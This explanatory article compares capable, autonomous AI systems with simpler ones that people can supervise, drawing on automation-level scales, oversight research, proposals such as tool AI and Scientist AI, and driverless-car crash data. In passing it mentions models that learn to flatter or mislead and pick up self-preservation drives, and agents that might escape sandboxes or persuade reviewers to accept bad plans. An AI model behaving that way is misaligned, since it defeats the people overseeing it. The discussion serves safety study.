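# Capability and controllability in AI systems that people supervise

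## What capability, autonomy and control mean for a supervisor

People supervise many machines that can act without them, such as autopilots, infusion pumps, air-defence batteries and, more recently, AI agents. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Whoever designs or buys such a machine has to decide how much it does before a person steps in. People have long disagreed about whether it is safer to have a capable system that needs little help or a simpler one that a person can follow and stop.

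An office that needs a report on how generative AI has affected the economy can give the whole job to an agent, which searches the literature, picks the datasets, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished document. Or it can use a weaker assistant that suggests each step, such as a search or a dataset, and waits for approval. The agent frees an employee for the day, but nobody has checked its choice of dataset, and a bad choice would affect every figure in the report. With the assistant, the employee can check the dataset before the analysis begins, provided they are still reading the requests after approving dozens of them.

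Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the user must approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work, from the agent's start to its next stop). So experienced users still supervise the agent, but they rely less on approving each action and more on interrupting it. These figures don't show whether this catches as many mistakes.

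The person responsible for watching a system and stepping in is its *supervisor*. Military and industrial writers usually say *operator*.

### Three quantities that vary separately

*Capability* is the range and difficulty of the tasks that a system can complete. An average success rate measures it poorly, because the rate depends on which tasks the tester included. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty and use the area under the curve as the measure of capability. One learning agent in their paper has an average success of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32. Adding more and more tasks that the agent cannot solve would push its average towards zero but leave the area unchanged. The shape of the curve also matters to a supervisor, because an agent that completes all the easy tasks and then fails abruptly as difficulty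 rises is easier to plan around than one with the same area whose failures are spread across easy and hard tasks.

*Autonomy* is how much a system does without a person deciding or approving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as something the developer chooses, rather than an automatic result of greater capability. In the paper's examples, a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day unsupervised. The paper uses a separate term, *agency*, for the range of actions an agent's tools allow, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction.

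This has some support in Anthropic's data. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, but if turn length depended only on capability, it should have jumped with each new model. The evidence is thin because Anthropic was measuring its own product, its pool of users was changing, and the longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January.

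Autonomy and capability are harder to separate in a test than in a definition. Feng and colleagues propose grading an agent's autonomy by the least human involvement it needs to reach a set score, with the top grade for an agent that needs none. But an agent may need a person because its developer made it ask, or because it is not capable enough to finish alone, and the grade by itself does not distinguish the two.

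*Controllability* is how reliably a person can direct, correct or stop a system in time to matter. It depends on the people and the setting as well as on the machine, so it can change while the machine stays the same. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe a self-driving car whose safety plan counts on somebody who can take over when rain cuts visibility or a sensor fails. Use the car to carry children on their own and the plan collapses, though the car drives exactly as well as it did before. (Burden and Hernández-Orallo also measure something that they name control. They mean the agent's command of its own actions, which is high when its path through a task varies little. A person's command of the agent is a different matter.)

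### The supervisor's place in the loop

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) defines the main arrangements between supervisor and machine. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked for more than 35 years on air-defence systems such as Patriot. Operators can run Patriot in more than one of these arrangements.

With a person *in the loop*, people keep the key functions and make most of the decisions, and the system does not act until somebody authorises it. With a person *on the loop*, which engineers also call supervisory control, the system runs everything itself while the operator sets goals, watches a display and intervenes when something looks wrong. Under full autonomy, as Hawley defines it, nobody can intervene. Feng and colleagues use the term more loosely. Their fully autonomous agent still has an emergency off-switch, so it falls just short of full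 autonomy by Hawley's definition.

The most important practical difference is what happens when the supervisor does nothing. With a supervisor in the loop, the system waits for approval, so inattention delays the work, whereas with a supervisor on the loop, the action goes ahead and inattention lets errors through. A supervisor in the loop can still let errors through by approving whatever the computer proposes without judging it, and Manheim and Homewood regard many such posts as a veneer of oversight on an automated process.

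The pace of the work often determines whether an operator can stay in the loop. Hawley judges the interception of a ballistic missile too complex and too brief for direct human participation, so the operator has to move onto the loop. In office work, approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The supervisor's work also changes. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described the jobs that automation was creating as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

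### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, sets out a ten-level scale that runs from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything. The line between in the loop and on the loop falls between level five, where the computer acts if the person approves, and level six, where it acts unless the person stops it in time.

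A single scale doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and let each part have its own level. The office could let its assistant do all the searching and still have a person decide which findings go to a client. They also stressed that automation changes the work people do as well as taking some of it away. An employee who used to write reports and now checks them has a different job and can make different mistakes.

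Later scales belong to particular industries, and the best known is probably the set of driving levels in the engineering standard SAE J3016. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues name five levels after the role that is left to the user:

| The user's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked | Plans and directs the whole job |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's part at any time |
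| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Pause it and request changes, perhaps without a way to take over |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Say yes or no, or supply something missing, such as a password |
| Observer | Does everything | Read the logs and press the off-switch |

The same model with the same tools can operate at any of these five levels. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five with the economic report from the office example. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their levels to sort agents by risk, with stricter governance for the higher ones.

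A level describes the design, but people may not behave as the design assumes. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators, accept that such models may poorly match what people do in complex working systems. One reason, according to Manheim and Homewood, is that levels record who decides and who acts, while many failures begin earlier, with the supervisor's *situation awareness*, the grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. A supervisor who has lost track of the job can therefore still count as an approver.

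### Control and oversight

Laws and company policies often ask for "human oversight" without saying whether the human must be able to intervene. Manheim and Homewood begin with Cullen and Brennan's research on company boards, which defines control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as watching what others do without doing it oneself. For an AI system, control means being able to act on the system, and oversight means watching and reviewing it.

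Manheim and Homewood then redraw the distinction between control and oversight by timing and by level of the organisation. In their account, control happens before or during operation, at the technical or working level, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to find failures, repair them and make future ones less likely. For example, a bank exercises control when it blocks a fraudulent transfer as it happens, and relies on oversight when it finds the fraud the next morning and reverses the payment. Oversight is enough in that case because the payment can be reversed.

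Oversight and control are not always easy to tell apart. An inspector at the end of a production line oversees the machines, but if you count the inspector as part of the line, the inspector is also one of its controls. Either way, oversight prevents harm only if it leads to control. For example, an alarm is useless if nobody who hears it can stop the machine.

Control can also exist without live oversight. The automation that drives a car's fuel injectors works too fast for anyone to watch, so engineers control it in advance by setting limits for every situation it can meet. They can do this because they know the whole system and the range of its conditions. People lack that knowledge when an AI agent changes a large piece of software. Manheim and Homewood point out that the people who maintain such software often cannot tell what a change will do, so watching the agent in real time achieves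 little, even if it works slowly enough for a person to follow.

### Four things that "simple" can mean

The fuel injector also shows why "keep it simple" is ambiguous advice. A "simple" system can be one with few interacting parts (low *internal complexity*), one with a single narrow task, one with little authority to act, or one whose behaviour a person can follow. Household appliances often have all four properties, which may be why people miss the ambiguity.

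A system's complexity is separate from its authority to act. A landmine has few parts, a single task and behaviour that anyone can describe in a sentence. Yet it has complete authority over that task, and nobody can recall it once someone steps on it. A large language model is among the most complex machines, but an agent built on one can have very little authority if a person must approve each step.

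| System | Few parts | Narrow task | Little authority | Behaviour a person can follow | Can a person stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fuel-injection control | Fairly few | Yes | Yes, within fixed limits | On paper, but not at running speed | No |
| Agent limited to a calculator, running unwatched | No | Yes | Yes | In part | Only if somebody looks |
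| General agent with approval at each step | No | No | Yes | Only if its steps make sense to the approver | Yes, before each step |

Engineers can set limits in advance more easily when a system has few parts and a narrow task. The kinds of simplicity that help a supervisor when the system fails are limited authority and behaviour that a person can follow, and they help only if the supervisor has time to use them.

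### Harm that gets through

A rough expression makes it possible to compare the different approaches:

**harm that gets through = number of tasks × error rate × share of errors not caught × cost per error**

The error rate is the share of tasks in which the system makes a mistake. A mistake counts as caught only if somebody notices it and acts before it does damage, so the third term depends on both oversight and control. The cost is the average over only the mistakes that nobody caught, because supervisors may catch the minor, obvious mistakes and miss the serious ones.

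There are three main views on how to make this product small:

- Keep systems simple enough for people to follow and stop. This view aims chiefly at the share of errors not caught, and limits on a system's authority also reduce the cost per error.
- Make systems capable enough to need little supervision. This view aims at the error rate, and accepts that people will catch fewer of the errors that remain.
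- Use design and training to get capability and control together. This view aims to lower the error rate and the uncaught share at once.

Changing an AI system's capability, autonomy or control also changes the other two. On Anthropic's public API, Claude's own classification of the records found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. People were therefore less involved in the work where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

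None of the three views sets out to reduce the number of tasks. The other terms in the expression give the harm per task, which is what people usually mean when they call one system safer than another. Total harm can rise while harm per task falls, because an office whose agent writes good reports will ask for more of them, and will later give the agent work that it would never have given to the assistant.

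## The case for simpler systems that people can supervise

People who want AI systems kept simple usually take it for granted that the systems will make mistakes. What concerns them is whether anybody will be able to catch those mistakes. No single author sets out the whole argument, but put together it goes like this:

1. Designers can't foresee every mistake that a system will make.
2. Somebody therefore has to be in a position to catch the ones they missed.
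3. To catch a mistake, a person has to understand what the system is doing and have enough time to act.
4. People have less understanding and less time as a system takes on a wider range of work and does it faster.
5. So designers should limit a system's scope to what people can follow.

American defence reformers made a similar case for simpler weapons in the 1980s.

Epic, a medical software company, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model looked accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting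 diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the use of complex models with no limit on their inputs. A simple model with the same input would have had the same flaw, but a person is more likely to spot the problem in a short list of inputs.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, took the point much further. He was explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend an institute that hoped to give a superintelligent AI provably "Friendly" goals. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof, because "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but pointed to cryptography, where people have spent decades proving that systems are secure and still find that a proof was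 wrong or relied on the wrong definition of security.

Much of the support for the fourth step comes from Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They grade systems by how much of a program the language model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints what the model writes. At successive levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, picks tools, and decides how long to keep working. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Each higher level gives an inaccurate model more ways to do damage, because an error early in a long run can affect everything after it. Mitchell and colleagues drew on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports to judge how more autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, efficiency and safety. Their analysis identifies where harm could come from but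 doesn't measure how often accidents happen at each level.

When the technology journalist Timothy Lee tested Claude Code, the agent asked his permission before running potentially harmful commands. He recalls in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025), from his newsletter Understanding AI, that he often didn't know what it was about to do or why. Approving the commands also took time and annoyed him, so he gave the agent blanket permission for many common ones.

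Supporters of the argument disagree most about the last step. "Scope" can mean the range of a system's tasks, its authority to act or the goals it pursues, so their proposals limit different things.

### Tools that advise and services with limits

Karnofsky wanted developers to build tools rather than agents, and his example was Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can take, adjust or ignore. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can build a tool wherever they can separate the calculating from the acting, which Karnofsky believed was possible with practically all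 modern software.

This *tool AI* could be far more intelligent than its users. Karnofsky distinguished it from an "oracle", which writers on AI risk usually imagined as an agent with its own goals, confined to answering questions. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anybody. It would recommend collecting more data when needed, and programmers could stop reviewing some of these requests once experience had shown that they were safe. Tool AI therefore limits a system's authority without limiting its capability. A programmer could easily remove this limit, though, by changing "display the action" back to "carry out the action".

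*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes dividing work among many AI systems. Drexler finds it hard to imagine why developers would treat biomedical research as a single task. Other writers had assumed this when they worried that an agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, because nobody had ruled it out. In Drexler's proposal, separate AI services would model biological systems, run experiments and compare project proposals, while physicians, patients and regulators kept their current powers. Each service would have a bounded task with limited time and resources. A system that did anything else, such as acquiring extra computers, would be less efficient at its task, so developers would tend to select against it.

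These services can be knowledgeable and powerful. A translation system needs broad knowledge of the world to translate well, but it only translates. Drexler also argues that supervision need not slow the work down. A design service exists to give people what they want, so consulting them is part of the job. He would have people guide applications closely and give much less attention to basic research on algorithms.

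Drexler admits that people could use such services to build dangerous agents, and that a service can do harm by giving people what they think they want. He also leaves for further study the conditions under which a group of services might start to behave like an agent. This gap is serious because a supervisor may be able to follow each service separately but not what they do together.

### Scientist AI

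Stopping a system from acting may not be enough if it has already acquired goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks current training methods can produce such goals. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers people approve of, which can teach it to flatter or mislead.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain and predict events without trying to bring anything about. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Scientists could use the system in their research, including research on how to build more intelligent AI safely. It could also check the actions an AI agent proposes and block dangerous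 ones.

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero says agency depends on affordances (the ways a system can affect the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. It aims to limit the system's affordances and goals while making it as intelligent as possible.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published a formal argument that this can be safe. It depends on how the developers prepare the data and train the system:

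- **Contextualisation** separates "somebody claimed X" from "X is true". If a company announces that its drug works, the training data record that the company made the claim, and whether the drug works remains an unknown for the system to estimate.
- **Consequence invariance** means that training never rewards the system for what happens after it gives an answer. A forecast of an election can't earn a reward by swaying voters.

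Ordinary code, which people can audit, handles any searching or tool use. Before that code releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. The predictor measures this chance in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the harm. If releasing an answer would raise the probability from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.7. When the rise exceeds a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

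Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors do this, and that no training signal favours them. The proof does not cover people who misuse the system, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or larger agents built around the predictor. The guardrail also can't recognise a hazard if nothing in the data points to it.

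Much of this is still theoretical. The 2026 argument gives requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm, and the team has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions. LawZero also names agentic extensions as its current direction of research in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for general readers. The 2025 paper acknowledged that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and feeding back the results of each action.

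Scientist AI is "simple" only in the sense that it has little authority. It could be enormously complex internally, and people would rely on it to watch agents that they couldn't follow themselves. Because they would be trusting one very capable system to supervise another, Scientist AI's honesty as a predictor would matter even more than if it were a research assistant.

### Limits on autonomy

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues against building AI systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. A program that predicts how proteins fold can be superhuman at its task without being general or autonomous, and Aguirre wants more AI of this kind. He wants governments to cap the computing power used for the largest systems and to impose the strictest legal liability on developers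 who combine all three properties. Scientist AI would meet his standard because it lacks autonomy, as would many of Drexler's services because they are narrow.

Mitchell and colleagues oppose agents at the top of their scale, which can write and run their own code beyond limits that people have set in advance, because such agents could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which a person keeps some control, though they accept that the risk still depends on the task and on what the person actually does. Coding agents now routinely write and run code, so in practice, whether one is acceptable depends almost entirely on the limits people set. The same agent could be acceptable in a locked-down test environment and unacceptable on a company's live servers.

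### Keeping the higher-level decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control without giving up advanced AI. They doubt that having a person approve every action will work, because it removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person either approves actions without checking them or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system. They recommend methods from older branches of engineering, such as audits, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and actions that people can reverse. They argue that few jobs need superhuman speed. In those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers give the fast parts to narrow automatic tools and keep people in charge of the overall system.

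Lee came to a similar view after he gave up on approving commands. He suggests that people "just not cede that much power to AI agents in the first place". Companies already follow the principle of *least privilege*, which gives each employee only the keys and files that the job requires. This principle is easier to apply to agents than to employees, because a company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task and put it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment containing only what the task needs. A person can then inspect the result without watching each step, and delete the copy if the work is bad.

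For decisions with higher stakes, Lee relies on a routine that large organisations already follow, in which people review a proposal before anyone carries it out. An agent could draw up the blueprint for a factory, for example. The chief executive might see it and realise that she had left something out of her instructions, and a contractor might know something that never reached the agent. Lee therefore thinks reviewers will remain useful however intelligent the agent is.

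One of Lee's readers objected that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it, and that review works only if the agent can't persuade the reviewers to accept a bad plan. Lee does not expect superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also depends on AI remaining not much more capable than people assisted by AI. All three therefore claim less than Bengio or Drexler, who intend their designs to work for superhuman systems too.

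| Proposal | What it withholds from the system | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: tool AI | Carrying out its own recommendations | Any level of intelligence, on any subject |
| Drexler: separate services | Open-ended tasks | Superhuman work on each bounded task, and some direct action |
| Bengio and colleagues: Scientist AI | Goals, and most ways of affecting the world | General intelligence, and use as a check on agents |
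| Aguirre | The combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Systems without all three |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Writing and running code beyond set limits | Semi-autonomous agents |
| Narayanan and Kapoor; Lee | Higher-level decisions, and access that a task doesn't need | Routine work with little step-by-step approval |

### Models that people can read

Most of these proposals allow the system to be a black box. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that many important decisions don't require one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she disputes the assumption that more accurate models have to be harder to understand.

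Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues produced a list of three rules that was about as accurate on data from Florida and that a defendant's lawyer could check by hand. The list predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anybody with more than three.

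Rudin's claim is strongest for tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, such as age or number of arrests. Many consequential decisions use data like this. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, in areas including criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old methods with a few hand-picked inputs. They see safety as a major reason for relying on these methods.

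The claim doesn't extend to most of what people now want from AI agents. A single pixel in a photograph or word on a page means little by itself, and nobody has a short list of rules that can write software or summarise a legal case. An office could use a readable model to decide which invoices to inspect, but it would still need a language model to draft the economic report. People who can read a rule may still not notice when it is wrong, so researchers have had to run experiments to find out whether they do.

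### Hazards that the user doesn't know about

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that a tool is only as safe as its user's knowledge of the hazards allows. He imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, he shares the plans online, and soon people everywhere have clean power. But he never asked whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. If he had, the model would have told him that it could, and now he can't take the plans back.

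The model in this story takes no action and deceives nobody, so it meets Karnofsky's definition of a tool. A table saw also depends on its operator, but most people can see how a saw might hurt them. Wentworth argues that powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for people, where they are least likely to know what could go wrong. He would rather build the safeguard into the machine, as in saws that stop when they touch skin, so that designers have to think of a hazard once instead of every user having to think of it every time.

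Google Maps itself has a milder version of the problem. The essayist Gwern Branwen observes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published 2016) that its directions change the traffic because huge numbers of drivers follow them. A driver can see that a route looks reasonable, but not that everyone's routes together are making an area more congested.

Defenders of tool AI can reply that they claim only that a tool doesn't work against its user, not that nothing will go wrong. This would remove one kind of danger and leave the ordinary kind, such as a baby getting hold of a knife. People have become better at handling ordinary dangers by learning from accidents, and AI can help them look for such dangers. Drexler would have services search every proposal for risks and possible misuses and report them to users and regulators, so that safety wouldn't depend on one user asking the right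 question. Before anyone saw the fusion design, Scientist AI's guardrail would estimate the harm from releasing it.

These replies weaken the objection, but they do so by accepting Wentworth's main recommendation, which is that designers build the search for hazards into the tool. The tool's safety then no longer depends on the supervisor's judgement alone. Learning from accidents also works poorly for something like the generator, where the first accident could be enormous. A system that couldn't design a fusion generator would avoid the problem, but nobody would get the cheap power.

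### Competition from agents

Even if tools are safer, people may not choose them. Branwen argues on economic grounds that a person who has to approve each decision eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. If the person takes up a share *h* of the total time, faster software can speed up the process by at most a factor of 1/*h*. For example, if human checks take half the time in a trading system, even infinitely fast software would only double its speed. A firm that removed the person could go much faster, even if its software were somewhat worse.

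The person may also stop improving the results. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that the programs suggested. From around 2007, he writes, human errors increasingly decided games, sometimes errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

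Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment and use the result to pick the next one. It can also decline to act and just report what it has found, so an agent with enough experience to know when to hold back should do at least as well as a tool. However, many of the choices he lists, such as which part of an input to concentrate on or how long to calculate, take place inside the computer, and Karnofsky's proposal doesn't forbid them. The agent's advantage is clearest when learning requires repeated action in the outside world, because a tool has to wait for a person to carry out each experiment.

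Karnofsky heard the argument from competition in 2012, when it was about a race for power between AI projects. He answered that anybody reckless enough to release an untested agent would also ignore the theories of safe goals that the institute was developing. He thought the sensible response was security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good reply to the institute, but it accepts that tools won't prevail over agents by themselves. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also expect competition between companies and between countries to favour more autonomous AI, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope that a safer way to get most of the benefits would make such an agreement easier.

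Drexler thinks the pressure to hand decisions to machines will affect some decisions much more than others. Missile guidance and financial trading reward speed, so he expects people to hand those over. Strategic decisions allow more time and carry higher stakes, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A government can spend years planning a nuclear strategy that includes an immediate response.

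Lee adds that many banks and hospitals could already work faster by cutting back on reviews, but they choose not to because the harm from a serious mistake would outweigh the time saved. If a factory takes a year to build, a week spent checking the blueprint makes little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies in earlier industries, including steamboats and meatpacking, competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them pay for the harm. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped decide the outcome. But these are only a few companies, in an industry where crashes are public and regulators can take a car off the road.

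All of these replies work best where decisions are slow and mistakes have serious consequences for whoever makes them. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and Drexler makes an exception for fast tactical decisions, which include many of the ones that military operators supervise. In everyday office work, most single mistakes do too little harm to justify a careful review. Lee, who had no competitor to worry about, gave Claude Code blanket permission to run common commands because he was tired of being asked.

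## The case for more capable systems that need less supervision

People who favour more capable systems expect most supervisors to stop checking eventually, as Lee did, so they would rather build a system that makes fewer mistakes.

One argument for more capable systems is that they make fewer mistakes for supervisors to catch. In the expression for harm that gets through, cutting the error rate to a tenth reduces harm as much as adding a supervisor who catches nine errors out of ten. The lower error rate also holds at any hour, and a software improvement can reach every copy of a system at once.

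A second argument is about speed. Some tasks, such as intercepting a ballistic missile, leave no time for a person to approve each action.

The third argument is that a system that mostly works but sometimes needs a person to take over could be more dangerous than either manual control or a finished system. It leaves the person with long periods of watching and an occasional emergency, and people are bad at that job. On this view, designers who don't want to go back to manual control should keep improving the system until nobody has to take over.

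### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, a phrase he takes from the design writer Donald Norman. It lies between manual control and automation that is both complete and reliable. In Hawley's experience, automation almost always leaves people some *residual functions*, the jobs the machine can't do, though many people imagine that a machine must be at one end of this range or the other.

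These jobs tend to be difficult because automated systems are often brittle. They work well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual or ambiguous ones, and leave people to handle those cases. By then the operator may have spent hours watching the machine perform well. Hawley writes that such operators are slower to notice a fault and regain control, and that they may have lost some of their manual skill. He applied this to cars in 2017, warning that drivers would not be able to drop whatever they were doing and take over smoothly.

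A better system could do more harm if its supervisor pays less attention. In an invented example, a clumsy system makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 trips, and its supervisor, who expects trouble, misses 1% of them, so ten get through. A better system makes only 100 errors, but its bored supervisor misses 20%, so 20 get through. A third system makes five errors, and all of them get through because nobody is watching. The second system does worst because its errors are ten times rarer than the first system's, but its supervisor misses a share 20 times larger. If that share had only doubled, the second system would have been safer than the first.

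By the same figures, without the bored supervisor the middle system would let through all 100 of its errors instead of 20. Removing the supervisor makes sense only once the system's own error rate is lower than the rate that system and supervisor achieve together.

Hawley didn't recommend pursuing full automation. He thought automation was not yet good enough to leave the middle ground and would probably stay there for the foreseeable future. He put more faith in expert operators and cautious use. People who argue for more capable systems accept his diagnosis but are more optimistic about the technology.

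### Why Google gave up on backup drivers

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, began with a system that needed a driver as backup. In 2012 it lent cars to employees who didn't work on the project, for the motorway part of their commute. They agreed to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over, and they knew cameras were recording them.

A 2015 Google progress report described a man in a partly self-driving car who turned round at 65 miles an hour to look for his laptop on the back seat so he could charge his phone. Waymo's chief executive later said that other drivers had put on make-up or fallen asleep. The company concluded that people trust such a system very quickly once they see it work, and then stop paying attention to the road. It dropped the feature and set out to build a car that would never need its passenger to drive.

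This was an informal trial of a company's own staff, and it produced anecdotes rather than a measured rate of inattention. But these drivers had more reason than most to pay attention, because they had signed a promise and were on camera.

Removing the driver also meant that the car had to deal with its own failures, usually by recognising that it couldn't continue and stopping somewhere safe. In the engineering standard for driving automation, such a car is Level 4, which means it does all the driving under certain conditions and nobody has to supervise it. At Level 2, which covers most systems on sale to the public, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at any moment.

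### Crash rates of driverless cars

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. It compares them with the about 222 billion miles that everybody else drove in those places over the same period. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

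The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as a reportable crash.

Waymo's researchers have published their own peer-reviewed comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles. The website Human Progress summarises the results as 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

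Waymo has since released figures for more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026, according to the trade newsletter EVwire. By these figures, Waymo had 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. Those two numbers imply about 48 such crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo. The intervals in this table come from a simple Poisson calculation on the number of Waymo crashes. They allow for chance in that number but not for errors in the human benchmark or in how crashes were classified.

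| Figures from | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction per mile | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million | Likely to be reported to police | 68% | 59% to 75% |
| Waymo, via EVwire | Over 220 million | Any injury | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo, via EVwire | Over 220 million | Airbag deployed | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Waymo, via EVwire | Over 220 million | Serious injury or death | 94% | 82% to 99% |

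IIHS and Waymo used different methods and got almost the same result for injuries, which makes the result more believable. Neither has enough data yet to show much about deaths. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, and at that rate you would expect only two or three in 220 million miles.

The human benchmark isn't high, because it includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A robotaxi's advantage may be smaller for a passenger whose alternative is a careful taxi driver.

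Total harm should also fall as long as robotaxi trips replace trips that people would have driven. If crashes per mile are 68% lower, people would have to travel roughly three times as far before there were as many crashes as before the switch.

### Driver assistance and the American regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has spent years investigating Tesla's supervised systems. In April 2024 it closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in foreseeable ways. It concluded that Autopilot was permissive and did too little to keep drivers engaged.

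Tesla calls its more capable system Full Self-Driving, but a driver must still watch the road. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million cars with this system. According to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which Sina Auto reposted as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light, the driver didn't correct the mistake in time, and the car hit another vehicle. In some of the reports without a crash, the driver may well have caught the mistake.

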